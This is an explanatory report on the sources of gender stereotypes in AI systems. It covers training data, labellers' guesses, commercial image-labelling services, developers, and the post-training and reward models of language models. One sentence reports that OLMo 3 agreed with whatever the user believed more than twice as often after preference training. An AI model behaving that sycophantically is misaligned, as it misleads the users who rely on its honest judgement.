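Seshadri and colleagues examined how much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion comes from a mismatched comparison between its outputs and its training data. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in training pictures whose captions named the same occupation, and found an average amplification of 12.57 percentage points.

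But the captions differed from the prompts. For example, the training pictures for "president" included heads of companies and associations, whereas the generator usually drew the leader of a country. Also, 59.5 per cent of the captions mentioned gender, but none of the prompts did. Gender appeared in 68 per cent of captions for female mechanics, compared with 30 per cent for male mechanics. This suggests that writers point out exceptions. It is more direct evidence than the Reddit and Wikipedia counts by Ju and colleagues, because the pictures show people's gender even when the captions leave it out.

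Suppose that 20 of 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women. At those rates, about 6 women and 56 men have captions that don't mention gender, so women are about 10 per cent of the people described simply as mechanics. If a generator draws women 10 per cent of the time for the prompt "mechanic", its output matches this part of its data.

The researchers repeated the comparison with more closely matched texts.

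| Training pictures in the comparison | Prompts | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| All captions naming the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
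| Captions without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure slightly understates the exaggeration, because many of those captions specified a gender, which the generator almost always drew. The 2.05 figure is a fairer estimate of how much Stable Diffusion exaggerates when its prompts match its training captions and don't specify gender. With ordinary prompts, 4.35 points remained unexplained, but the amount varied greatly with wording, from 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". Some of this unexplained exaggeration may come from CLIP, which Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts and whose training data are not public.

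Although this result changes the explanation, users still get stereotyped pictures. Most people who want a picture of a mechanic don't specify a gender, so about 10 per cent of the mechanics they see will be women, compared with 20 per cent in the training data. The cause is still in the data, where gender is mentioned mainly when it is unexpected, but it can't be found by looking only at the overall share of women among mechanics.

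### Voices and surroundings

Counts from the training data predict a model's outputs fairly well for broad comparisons between occupations or kinds of people, as the results for CLIP, Stable Diffusion and the OLMo base model showed. They predict outputs less well when the model has other clues to a person's gender.

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studied programs that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. To translate "I have become a student" into Italian, a program must choose between *diventata* for a woman and *diventato* for a man. The programs had learned from a single public dataset, so the researchers could count how often each form occurred in it. On average, about 70 per cent were masculine.

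A program that followed these counts would use the more common form of each word. But when the main model produced a feminine form, it was the rarer of the two in 86 to 92 per cent of cases. The model was relying partly on the speaker's voice, and often on how the speaker said "I". By masking the most influential parts of the recording, the researchers could reverse 52 to 67 per cent of the feminine choices but only 19 to 25 per cent of the masculine ones. The model therefore seems to use the masculine form by default and the feminine only in response to cues in the speaker's voice.

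The researchers also removed the information from the recording to see which form the text-producing part of the model would favour. It gave masculine forms an average probability of 0.74 to 0.81, compared with a share of 0.68 to 0.71 in the training data. Conti and colleagues call this amplification. However, a second group of models with a different design, although trained on the same dataset, gave masculine forms a probability of only 0.63 to 0.64, less than their share in the data. The test is somewhat artificial, because the models never had to translate without a recording during training.

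The models with a weaker average preference for masculine forms made less use of the speaker's voice and got only 39 to 50 per cent of feminine terms right, compared with 77 to 81 per cent for the main model. A model's average preference for masculine forms is therefore a poor guide to how often it will misgender someone.

These results still depend on the training data, since the model must have learned from the recordings which voices go with which endings. But they show that counting words without considering the voices that spoke them misses much of what the model learned.

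Models may infer a person's gender from something merely mentioned near them in a text. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) asked nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open ones, for the likely gender of the person in sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". When these sentences mentioned something associated with women, 34.8 per cent of answers were "female", compared with 14.2 per cent when the sentence mentioned only someone walking down the street. Across all 124 things tested, some associated with women and some with men, being near the thing shifted answers 73 per cent as much as using it or taking part in it.

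Part of the larger shift may be justified, because more women than men probably shop at cosmetics stores. Walking past one is much weaker evidence of gender, yet its effect was nearly as large. The test used short sentences and usually asked about gender directly, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary writing.

Clues from the surroundings could also cause amplification if a model counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds that a person is a man are 7 to 3 given their occupation, and also 7 to 3 given a hard hat in the scene. If everyone in the occupation wears a hard hat, the hat adds no information. A model that treated it as separate evidence would multiply the odds to 49 to 9, or 84 per cent men, the same result as lowering the temperature to 0.5. None of these studies tested whether models make this mistake.

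### How many women the data would need

Biderman and colleagues consider a developer who wants an image generator to draw women in an occupation as often as they appear in US labour statistics. They ask what share of women the training data should contain. They conclude that matching the share in the labour statistics is not enough, and that no known training method produces the desired result.

Suppose the target is for women to be 20 per cent of the mechanics an image generator produces, and captions continue to mention gender for 68 per cent of female mechanics and 30 per cent of male ones. Women would have to be about 35 per cent of all mechanics in the training pictures to be 20 per cent of those whose captions don't mention gender. If the generator also squares the odds, as a temperature of 0.5 does in the two-word example, women would have to be about 52 per cent of all mechanics in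 the training pictures. The required share would be lower if writers mentioned gender less often as female mechanics became more common. For a language model, post-training would also change the required share, since Gadhia and colleagues found that it raised the odds of a female character.

An explanation based on data therefore has to cover how often women appear in each role, which training examples resemble the request, what else appears with the person in those examples, and how the system turns what it has learned into an answer. Women make up 52 per cent of the mechanics in these training pictures but only 20 per cent of the mechanics the generator draws, so counting the training pictures alone would not predict its output.

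## What labellers and developers contribute

To count the women in a set of training pictures, someone has to decide which of the people are women. Sometimes the picture doesn't show this, so the labeller guesses. The label doesn't record whether it was a guess, so a model trained on it can't separate guesses from what labellers saw.

Labellers matter more for some systems than for others. Language models need no labels in pretraining, and the captions in LAION-400M came from the web rather than from hired labellers. But programs that describe photographs, detect offensive posts or score the quality of recordings often learn directly from labellers' judgements.

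### How a guess becomes training data

COCO is a collection of everyday photographs that researchers use to train and test captioning programs. Its 2017 version has 118,288 training images, most of them with five captions written by people. One photograph shows a blurred figure doing a wheelie on a motorcycle. The master's thesis *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) uses it as an example of a picture that gives no clue to the person's gender. Two labellers wrote "person" and three wrote "man".

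The three labellers who wrote "man" may well have been right, since most stunt riders are probably men, but their captions don't show that they were guessing. In training, the captioning model receives the picture and learns to predict the captions word by word. A model trained on this picture alone would do best to give "man" a probability of 60 per cent, "person" 40 per cent and "woman" zero. Software that always picks the most likely word would then write "man" every time, although two of the five labellers had avoided it. Because the rider is a blur, the model has little except the motorcycle to connect with the word.

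Bhargava found the same tendency in a model trained on COCO. The model called a motorcyclist "a man" when the picture didn't show the rider's gender, and did the same for a cyclist who was clearly a woman. Calling someone "a man" can also affect the rest of the caption, because each word depends on the words before it. In the training captions, "a man in a" occurs 2,658 times and is followed by "suit" 433 times. The model described people in a bathroom, at a laptop and with a mobile phone as men in suits and ties, though none of them was wearing either.

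Labellers who guess gender can also make the captions more skewed than the pictures, just as a program exaggerates the share of women if it guesses "woman" for every cook whose gender it can't tell. Suppose 80 of 100 photographed motorcyclists are men, gender is visible in half the pictures of each gender, and labellers write "man" for the rest. The captions will then show 90 per cent men. This exaggeration happens before training, so even a model that matched its captions perfectly would reproduce it.

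### When labellers disagree and when they agree

Labellers' guesses about gender are easiest to spot when their captions conflict. Bhargava's counts total 615 COCO images in which some labellers called a person male and others called the same person female. In one, two labellers called a distant snowboarder a woman, two said a man, and one wrote "snowboarder". Such conflicts occur in fewer than 5 per cent of comparable images of one person.

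Four of the five labellers described a woman and one a man in 77 images, while the reverse happened in 47, even though all five agreed on a man in 5,058 images and on a woman in 3,012. If the majority was usually right, labellers mistook women for men almost three times as often as they mistook men for women, relative to these totals.

Labellers also used neutral words more often for men. Among images in which at least four captions gave the same gender and none gave the other, 39 per cent of those showing men had one caption with a neutral word such as "person", compared with 31 per cent of those showing women. This fits the idea that people treat men as the default human. It could also teach a model that a "person" is usually a man.

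When labellers guess the same gender, their captions don't conflict, so counting conflicts misses these guesses. For example, three of the five people who captioned a figure curled up in bed wrote "woman" or "girl", and the other two wrote "child". Bhargava had the impression that labellers guessed "man" far more often than "woman", but could not measure this because someone would first have to decide which of the thousands of pictures were ambiguous.

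van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, identified the same problem in another collection, which has more than 30,000 photographs with five descriptions each. One photograph shows a blond young woman and a bald man with folded arms, looking at each other. One labeller wrote roughly that. The other four added things that the picture doesn't show, such as a talk about job performance, and two of them called the man "her boss". The folded arms may have suggested a reprimand, but the two could equally have been colleagues.

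van Miltenburg calls such additions unwarranted inferences and sorts them into six groups: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relationship, and status or occupation. Labellers took adults with children for parents, and men and women together for lovers. They had seen the photographs without any context, so they supplied their own. Julia Hockenmaier, the lead researcher behind Flickr30K, told the technology site Motherboard that stereotypes in some of the captions would be no surprise, although the aim had been to collect factual descriptions.

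The examples came from browsing part of the collection, so they don't show how common the problem is. Developers often treat agreement between labellers as a sign of good data, but the examples show that labellers may agree because they share a stereotype. Van Miltenburg nevertheless argues against simply removing such captions, because they represent how people describe pictures. A program that interprets what people say may need to know that they probably mean a man when they say "baseball player".

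Shared guesses also distort testing, because researchers often use human captions as the correct answers. If labellers wrote "man" for ambiguous people in the test pictures too, a system that guesses "man" will score better than one that writes "person". *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) acknowledges that its method can detect only the stereotypes that the system adds, because it treats human captions as correct.

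Better instructions can prevent some of the guessing by labellers. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), researchers had three workers label each of 28,315 people in COCO pictures, left out people too small to judge, and allowed the answer "unsure". But relabelling can't correct a shortage of women in the pictures themselves. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) describes a similar effort for Open Images, a collection of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. After the relabelling, most of the people given a gender label were still labelled as looking masculine.

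### True labels, unevenly applied

Correct labels can still contribute to a stereotype, depending on which ones a system returns. Hundreds of labels could accurately describe a photograph of a politician, including "official", "brown hair" and "smile".

In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) used official portraits of members of the US Congress to test Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures. The portraits suit this test because everyone in them has the same job and is dressed for it. After adjusting for race, age and party, the researchers estimated that a woman's portrait received 5.3 labels about her body or physical traits and a man's 1.8. A woman's portrait received 3 occupation labels and a man's 4.7. The only occupation label that the service gave to women more often than men was "television presenter".

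Real differences in appearance explain little of this. The service gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half the women and hardly any of the men, though the researchers found visible hair in 98 per cent of the women's portraits and 97 per cent of the men's. It labelled more than 90 per cent of the women as smiling but fewer than 25 per cent of the men. The researchers counted 91 per cent of the women and 86 per cent of the men as smiling, although they warn that smiles are hard to judge. When hired workers separately checked pictures the politicians had posted on Twitter, they mostly agreed with the service's labels, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the bias.

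Labellers could have caused this pattern by mentioning women's hair and men's jobs. The pictures could also have caused it, if the women in the training data were mostly models and the men mostly executives. Google hasn't published the data or the design of the service, so Schwemmer and colleagues could not determine the cause. Services from Amazon and Microsoft had similar biases. Microsoft's service returned "kitchen" for some portraits of women with no kitchen in them, which is hard to explain as a result of choosing which accurate labels to include.

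Developers also decide which labels are available. ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million pictures widely used to train image-labelling systems, took its categories from WordNet, a catalogue of English words begun in the 1980s. Schwemmer and colleagues recount that WordNet contained misogynistic terms, which ImageNet's designers and labellers attached to photographs of people. Even an unprejudiced labeller would have had to work from that list. ImageNet's maintainers later removed many of the most offensive terms.

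A cause is harder to find for judgements of taste. The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) reports on commercial tools that score how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is, so that websites can restrict it. Two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through them and found that pictures of women tended to score higher than comparable ones of men. Microsoft's tool scored a photograph of two women in underwear at 96 per cent and one of two men in underwear at 14 per cent. It also classified a US National Cancer Institute picture of how to do a breast examination as explicitly sexual, with 82 per cent confidence.

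Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told The Guardian that straight men had probably labelled the training pictures, and that they might see exercise in a photograph of a man but sex in a similar photograph of a woman. Another possibility was that the labellers came from a more conservative culture. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, because nobody in the report knew who the labellers were. Microsoft replied that its first checks did not suggest more false alarms for women than for men.

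One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, tested the tool on himself. Bare-chested and in long trousers, he scored below 22 per cent. The score rose to 97 per cent when he put on a bra, and was 99 per cent when someone held the bra next to him. The tool was responding strongly to the bra, whoever was wearing it. It could have learned this from labellers who find bras suggestive, or from training images in which bras appear mostly in pornography that any labeller would have called sexual.

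### Separating the labeller from the item

To isolate the labellers' influence, researchers have different groups of people label the same items. They can then train a model on each group's labels and compare the models.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined how labellers' beliefs relate to their ratings of offensive language. In the first study, 641 Americans answered questionnaires about their beliefs and rated the same 15 social media posts, five of which were hostile to Black people. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate those five posts as less racist (correlation −0.57). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post, as in an ordinary labelling project. The association was in the same direction.

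Women rated the hostile posts as more racist than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation. This difference accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation between participants, whereas racist beliefs account for about a third. A developer who wanted labellers to recognise racism would therefore learn much more by asking about their beliefs than their gender.

The researchers then tested whether Perspective, a widely used commercial program that scores how toxic a text is, reflects particular groups' views. For the hostile posts, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people low in them, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For posts in African American English, its scores followed women's racism ratings more closely than men's. Sap and colleagues describe this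 part as a pilot. A correlation with one group's ratings doesn't prove that similar people labelled Perspective's training data. The researchers also studied race and left sexism for later work.

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, used a similar design for sexism. Their data came from a public competition in which six people had labelled each of 6,920 English and Spanish tweets as sexist or not. The researchers fitted a model of the form

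log odds of "sexist" = labeller's demographic group + tweet + individual labeller

Each tweet was labelled by several people and each person labelled several tweets, so the model could estimate the effects of tweets and labellers separately. The content of the tweet mattered most, while gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together explained about 8 per cent of the variance. Labellers can contribute more than this, because two women of the same age and education can hold opposite views about what is sexist, and the model counts that difference under the individual labeller.

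Companies that make artificial voices ask listeners to rate recordings from 1 to 5, then train a program to predict the average rating. *MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that men gave slightly higher ratings than women, 2.99 against 2.89 on average. The gap was 0.17 for the worst recordings and 0.03 for the best. A program the researchers trained on the averages predicted men's ratings more accurately than women's, with a mean squared error of 0.372 for men and 0.430 for women, even though each recording had more female than male listeners.

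Ren and colleagues conclude that the averages reflect a male standard of quality. Another explanation is that women's ratings were more spread out, which could have made them harder to predict. When the researchers built a program with a separate output for each gender, these were hardly better than its general one. The error fell from 0.335 to 0.332 for men's ratings and stayed at 0.366 for women's.

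Male listeners gave slightly higher scores than female listeners, but this is a difference in leniency, not a gender stereotype. Men rated female speakers 0.140 points above male speakers, and women rated them 0.142 points above. Replacing all the male listeners with women would therefore have lowered the scores slightly but left the gap between female and male voices almost unchanged.

In the French hospital study, Ngo and colleagues gave people and models the same items. Both guessed "male" more often for patients who were retired, single or widowed, and "female" more often for patients who lived with others. People and models could both have learned this pattern from the society around them, so the result doesn't show that the models learned it from labellers.

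The split among the nine human participants is more relevant to labelling. A developer who had hired only the four who mostly stayed neutral would have got largely neutral labels for the same records. Nine people are too few to show how common either habit is, and the researchers present this part only as a demonstration of the method.

### An experiment with programmers

Researchers can study developers in the same way, by giving different programmers the same data and comparing the programs they write. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) did this with about 400 engineers. Most were taking a university course in machine learning, and the others were freelancers with an average of almost four years' experience. Each had to write a program that predicted people's scores on a mathematics test from biographical details, and apply it to 20,000 people outside the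 training data.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Representative sample | None |
| Biased sample | None |
| Biased sample | A reminder that the data might be biased |
| Biased sample | The reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting the bias |

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had registered the design in advance, also under the title *Biased Programmers?*. According to their plan, the biased sample contained people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. If such a sample leaves out many of the women who score well, a program trained on it will underestimate how good women are at mathematics. The researchers knew everyone's real score, so they could measure each program's errors. They also tested the programs on pairs of people who were identical except for gender.

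Biased predictions came mostly from the biased data, but better data also changed how the programmers worked. Engineers with the representative sample spent more hours on the task and responded more to rewards for accuracy, and this extra effort produced a third of the benefit of the better data. Engineers may see less point in refining a program when the data are poor.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women wrote less biased programs than men, or that engineers wrote less biased programs if their Implicit Association Test results showed a weaker link between men and careers. Only 29 per cent of the engineers were women, roughly 115 people spread over four groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. But the researchers had included the comparison between typical and untypical programmers in their registered plan, so they did not go looking for a result afterwards.

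They did find one advantage of mixing the genders. Two men's programs tended to make errors on the same people, while a man's and a woman's errors overlapped less. If two programs have equally large random errors with variance v, and the correlation between them is r, averaging their predictions gives an error variance of

v × (1 + r) / 2

Averaging removes only 10 per cent of the variance when the correlation is 0.8, but 30 per cent when it is 0.4. A mixed pair can therefore be more accurate than a pair of men. Averaging doesn't remove an error they share, though, so if both programs underestimate women's scores by five points, their average will too.

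The reminder also made programs more accurate but, on average, no less biased. The written guide reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it, and engineers given the guide did worse overall than those given only the reminder.

The experiment covers a narrow part of a developer's work. The engineers received their data and a clear target, the real test scores. Developers of commercial systems also choose the source material, write the labellers' instructions and decide when the product is good enough. Schwemmer and colleagues mention engineers who listened to the music playlists their program produced and kept adjusting it until the playlists sounded right to them. A developer's own beliefs can influence these decisions more, and nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on them.

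### Would more women in AI work change the output?

Women are a minority in AI work. UN Women's figure of 30 per cent comes from the International Labour Organization, according to Carmo. Women hold 16 per cent of research positions, according to Women Entrepreneurs Review's *UN Women Warns Gender Gap in AI is Hardwiring Bias into Tech* (2026). LinkedIn data published in August 2026 show that women made up 26 per cent of the people hired for AI jobs in 2025, according to Allwork.Space's *Women Made Up Just 26% Of AI Hires In 2025, LinkedIn Finds* (2026). The data also show that women hold 13 per cent of top executive posts at AI companies across 27 countries, as Salivio (2026) reports in *Women hold 13% of AI C-suite roles, LinkedIn finds*.

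CIO Dive reports from the same research that women's share of AI jobs is about 10 percentage points below their share of other jobs. AI jobs pay well and are growing quickly in number. In HCAMag's *Women 'remain underrepresented' in AI roles despite jobs boom*, LinkedIn's Audrey Lobo-Pulo says women are missing out at every stage, from getting hired to leading the companies.

That argument is about fairness in employment, and it would be just as strong if AI systems had no gender bias. UN Women also claims that the shortage of women builds bias into the systems, but that claim needs evidence from the systems' outputs.

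The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that having more women as developers and labellers would reduce gender bias. In the one experiment that compared them, female engineers' programs were no less biased than men's. Female listeners favoured female voices just as much as male listeners did, and fiction by women described male and female characters in almost the same way as fiction by men. However, women rated racist posts more severely than men did, so labellers' gender can affect some judgements, though much less than their beliefs do. Women and men grow up in the same society, so a woman may be as likely as a man to picture an engineer as male.

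The workforce figures are also a poor guide to who does the labelling, because a company with few women among its engineers could still have a majority of women among its labellers. Women gave 54 per cent of the ratings in the speech data and were 54 per cent of the participants in the larger study of offensive posts.

Women on a team could still make a difference in ways none of these studies measured. They might be quicker to notice that a tool treats a breast examination as pornography, or more willing to delay a product because of it. Comparing existing companies would not show whether women made the difference, because a company with more women may also have better data, a larger budget or managers who already care about stereotypes. A fair test would randomly assign developers to teams with different proportions of women and give every team the same money and source material. Each team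 would choose its own data, write its own labelling instructions and decide when to stop, and the researchers would compare the stereotypes in the finished systems.

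## How training after pretraining changes the stereotypes

Few people use base models. Most use chatbots, which have also been through post-training, where human raters judge the model's responses. If raters' beliefs cause gender stereotypes, the stereotypes should appear or grow during post-training.

### Where human judgement enters

Training on example answers works much like pretraining. The model receives a request and learns to predict a good answer to it, one token at a time. People or other models write the answers, and developers choose which ones to include.

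The raters who compare answers for preference training are paid workers, often hired through crowdwork or contractors, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out. Developers then train a reward model to score the preferred answer A above the rejected answer B, using the loss

−log σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a warm reference letter for a woman to a formal one. The average loss is smallest when the warm letter scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the formal one.

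Next, developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In theory, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, explain, each answer ends up with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(β × score)

where β is larger if the penalty is weaker. If the model originally wrote both kinds of letter equally often, the odds of a warm one become 1.5^β to 1. That means 60 per cent warm letters at β = 1, 77 per cent at β = 3 and 88 per cent at β = 5. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model, much as a low temperature exaggerates a small majority.

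Hiring more raters would not remove a preference if they all share it, just as averaging two programs' predictions doesn't remove an error they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about raters who work under stress. They propose a way to test it but have no data on gender.

Some developers leave out the reward model and directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Training on tasks with checkable results involves no raters, because a program marks the mathematics or the code.

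Preference training doesn't always involve human raters. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OLMo 3's preference data consist of about 260,000 pairs. The developers made 125,000 of them with a rule that pairs an answer with a worse one, and another 125,000 using the judgement of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The remaining 10,000 were artificial conversations. The model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes preference training for the reasoning version as a way to make the model more capable by contrasting better and worse answers, whereas earlier work had mainly used it to match human values.

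A model can still pick up social habits from such data. After preference training, OLMo 3 went along with whatever the user believed (sycophantic agreement) more than twice as often as before.

### More women in the same order

Gadhia and colleagues had the base model and the three later versions of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 write short life stories. Every prompt named one of 15 occupations and gave the person's level of education. The prompts stated the person's gender for half of the 19,200 stories and left it to the model for the other half. A second program inferred the person's gender from names, pronouns and descriptions. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the stories whose prompts stated the gender.

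When the model chose the person's gender, the odds that it chose a woman rose after every stage of training. Odds are the number of women for each man, so 20 women and 80 men give odds of 0.25. After adjusting for occupation, education and temperature, the researchers found that the odds were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after training on checkable tasks.

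Multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises a 20 per cent share of women to 44 per cent (0.25 × 3.14 = 0.785, and 0.785 / 1.785 = 0.44) and a 60 per cent share to 82 per cent. Both shares rise by more than 20 points, but the occupation that started with fewer women still has fewer.

Occupation had a much larger effect than training. The table shows what the estimates imply for a base model that makes 60 per cent of its artists women. The 60 per cent is an illustrative assumption, but the odds relative to artists come from the study.

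| Occupation | Odds of a woman relative to artists | Women, base model (%) | Women, after all post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 8.21 | 92 | 97 |
| Artist | 1 | 60 | 82 |
| Engineer | 0.23 | 26 | 52 |
| Programmer | 0.14 | 17 | 40 |
| Mechanic | 0.016 | 2 | 7 |
| Carpenter | 0.006 | 1 | 3 |

After post-training, about half of the engineers are women, but carpenters and mechanics are still almost all men, and the order of occupations ranked by their share of women is exactly the same as before. Looking only at engineers would therefore give the false impression that post-training had removed the stereotype.

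In the earlier example of the nurses, the log odds of a woman were the sum of an association gap, which depends on the occupation, and a representation term, which is the same for every occupation. Post-training adds log(3.14), or 1.14, to every occupation's log odds, just as more women in the data would. The difference in log odds between secretaries and engineers therefore stays at log(8.21/0.23), or 3.58.

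However, the statistical model partly guarantees this result, because it uses a single multiplier for all 15 occupations and so couldn't have detected a change in their order. The separate results for each occupation support a weaker claim, that the jobs men dominate most remained the least likely to have women in them. Post-training may well affect some jobs more than others. The figures that Thaler and colleagues published for an earlier OLMo imply that post-training multiplied the odds of a woman by about 17 in architecture and engineering but only by about 5 in construction. The increase also doesn't extend to every kind of character, since OLMo 3 made only 3.2 per cent of its talking animals female.

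OLMo 3 overrepresented women relative to the US labour force in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and the excess grew with each training stage. It began before post-training, as women's share in the base model's writing was already above the official figure in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers checked. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the model to fill in missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity", which could have encouraged it to write about people other than white men.

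### Why the example answers don't explain the increase

Most of the increase came during training on example answers. On the logarithmic scale, this stage accounts for 73 per cent of the total change, preference training for 16 per cent and the checkable tasks for 11 per cent. The last two increases may be due to chance, because Gadhia and colleagues compared each stage with the base model, not with the stage before it, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The 95 per cent interval for preference training runs from 1.65 to 4.65.

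The largest step also has the weakest comparison. The base model's prompt ended with the opening of a story ("The carpenter is"), whereas the later versions were instructed to write one, so some of the change could come from the new wording. The three later versions all received the same prompts, so this problem doesn't affect comparisons between them.

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither the overall count of gendered words in the example answers nor the count for the 15 occupations explains the increase, if it is real. They counted 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, a surplus of 7.7 per cent. A model that started from an even split and moved to match these totals would reach odds of about 1.08, far short of 2.31. Mentions of the 15 occupations leaned towards men, which should have pushed the model in the opposite direction.

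Their check on occupations has a weakness, though. Their program read the users' requests to decide whether an engineer in the data was a woman or a man, but training on example answers normally teaches a model to write the answers. A user might ask for a story about an engineer without mentioning gender, for instance, and the answer might make the engineer a woman.

Another problem with the overall count is that most of its words probably come from texts unlike the test. With Stable Diffusion, the training captions that resembled a prompt predicted the pictures better than all the captions together did. If language models behave similarly, the characters in example stories about a person at work matter more than the overall count. Ten thousand such stories with a heroine, each containing 15 more female words than male ones, would together contain 150,000 more female words than male ones.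 That is less than the whole surplus, but it could be enough to teach the model that the main character of a story is usually a woman. Nobody has counted the gendered words in these work stories alone.

### Stories about women become more alike

Post-training also changed how varied the stories were when the researchers chose the gender. They measured variety by turning each story into a vector and calculating the average distance between stories written from the same prompt. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men, by 0.23 of a standard deviation. After every stage of post-training, stories about men were between 0.69 and 0.99 of a standard deviation more varied than in the base model. Stories about women became 0.27 of a standard deviation more varied after training on example answers, but after the later stages they were no more varied than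 in the base model. By the end, they were about half a standard deviation less varied than stories about men.

Stories about both women and men became less positive in tone, but less so for women. Together, these results suggest that the finished model portrays women at work with less variety than men, and somewhat more positively. The difference in variety largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself, so it seems to depend on the prompt saying that the person is a woman. Perhaps stating her gender leads the model to make it the subject of the story.

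These effects were all small compared with that of the main character's job. The researchers also scored how favourably each story presented its main character. The gap between teachers and mechanics was 2.15 standard deviations, roughly ten times the gap between women and men in the base model.

### The same pattern in ten other models

OLMo 3 is a single small model, but Chen and colleagues found much the same combination in ten models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Women were the main characters in about 65 per cent to more than 80 per cent of the stories, depending on the model. For 35 of the 106 occupations, at least 80 per cent of the characters across all the models were women. Only five occupations had at least 80 per cent men. Even lawyers and emergency medical workers were often mostly women.

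The researchers compared the order of occupations using a measure called Kendall's tau. It checks, for every pair of occupations, such as lawyer and plumber, whether the model and the benchmark agree on which has the larger share of men. Tau is the proportion of pairs on which they agree minus the proportion on which they disagree. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

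| Model | Tau with people's beliefs | Tau with US labour statistics | Shortfall of men against labour statistics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.62 | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | 0.59 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.64 | 0.56 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.64 | 0.54 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.54 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.34 | 18 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B had the largest shortfall of men of the ten models, but its output followed the stereotyped order more closely than that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had a much smaller shortfall. The total number of women is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a model associates gender with occupation.

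All ten models matched people's beliefs more closely than the official statistics, but sometimes only by a small margin. Ignoring ties, GPT-4o agreed with the beliefs on about 78 per cent of pairs and with the statistics on about 77 per cent. The comparison may favour beliefs slightly. For example, the survey has separate ratings for "writer" and "author", while the official statistics have one figure for both, so the official order contains ties that no model is likely to match.

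A more serious problem is that the labour statistics are about twenty years newer than the 2003 survey of beliefs. People's beliefs in 2003 presumably partly reflected who held which jobs at the time. A model that had learned from old text who held which jobs in 2003 could therefore appear to have learned people's beliefs. Comparing the same stories with labour statistics from 2003 would help to show which of the two it had learned.

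Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the high share of women. As evidence, they gave the same prompt to GPT-2 XL, which predates the widespread use of post-training, and 82 per cent of the main characters in its stories were men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training. The OLMo 3 results suggest that post-training is only part of the answer, because the base model already wrote about more women than the labour statistics would predict. Something in pretraining or in the prompts must also have changed since GPT-2.

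### Gender stereotypes in reward models

If preference training teaches stereotypes, the reward model is a likely route. Researchers can test reward models directly by comparing the scores they give to two versions of a text.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and examined five highly ranked ones in detail. One of their tests, StereoSet, offers two ways of continuing a short text, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, gave the stereotyped version the higher score in about 64 per cent of the pairs on gender and 58 per cent of those on occupations, but in only 43 per cent of those on race and 40 per cent of those on religion. Because these opposite leanings cancelled out, its figure for all pairs was about 51 per cent, which looks almost perfectly neutral.

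All five models favoured gender stereotypes to some degree, but most favoured racial ones less than half the time. The wider group included 16 models built specifically as reward models. Twelve of these had a statistically significant preference for gender stereotypes, and none had a significant preference against them. On race, seven favoured stereotypes and seven avoided them. The seven that avoided racial stereotypes were the highest-ranked on a standard test of reward models, but high-ranking models were no better on gender than lower-ranked ones.

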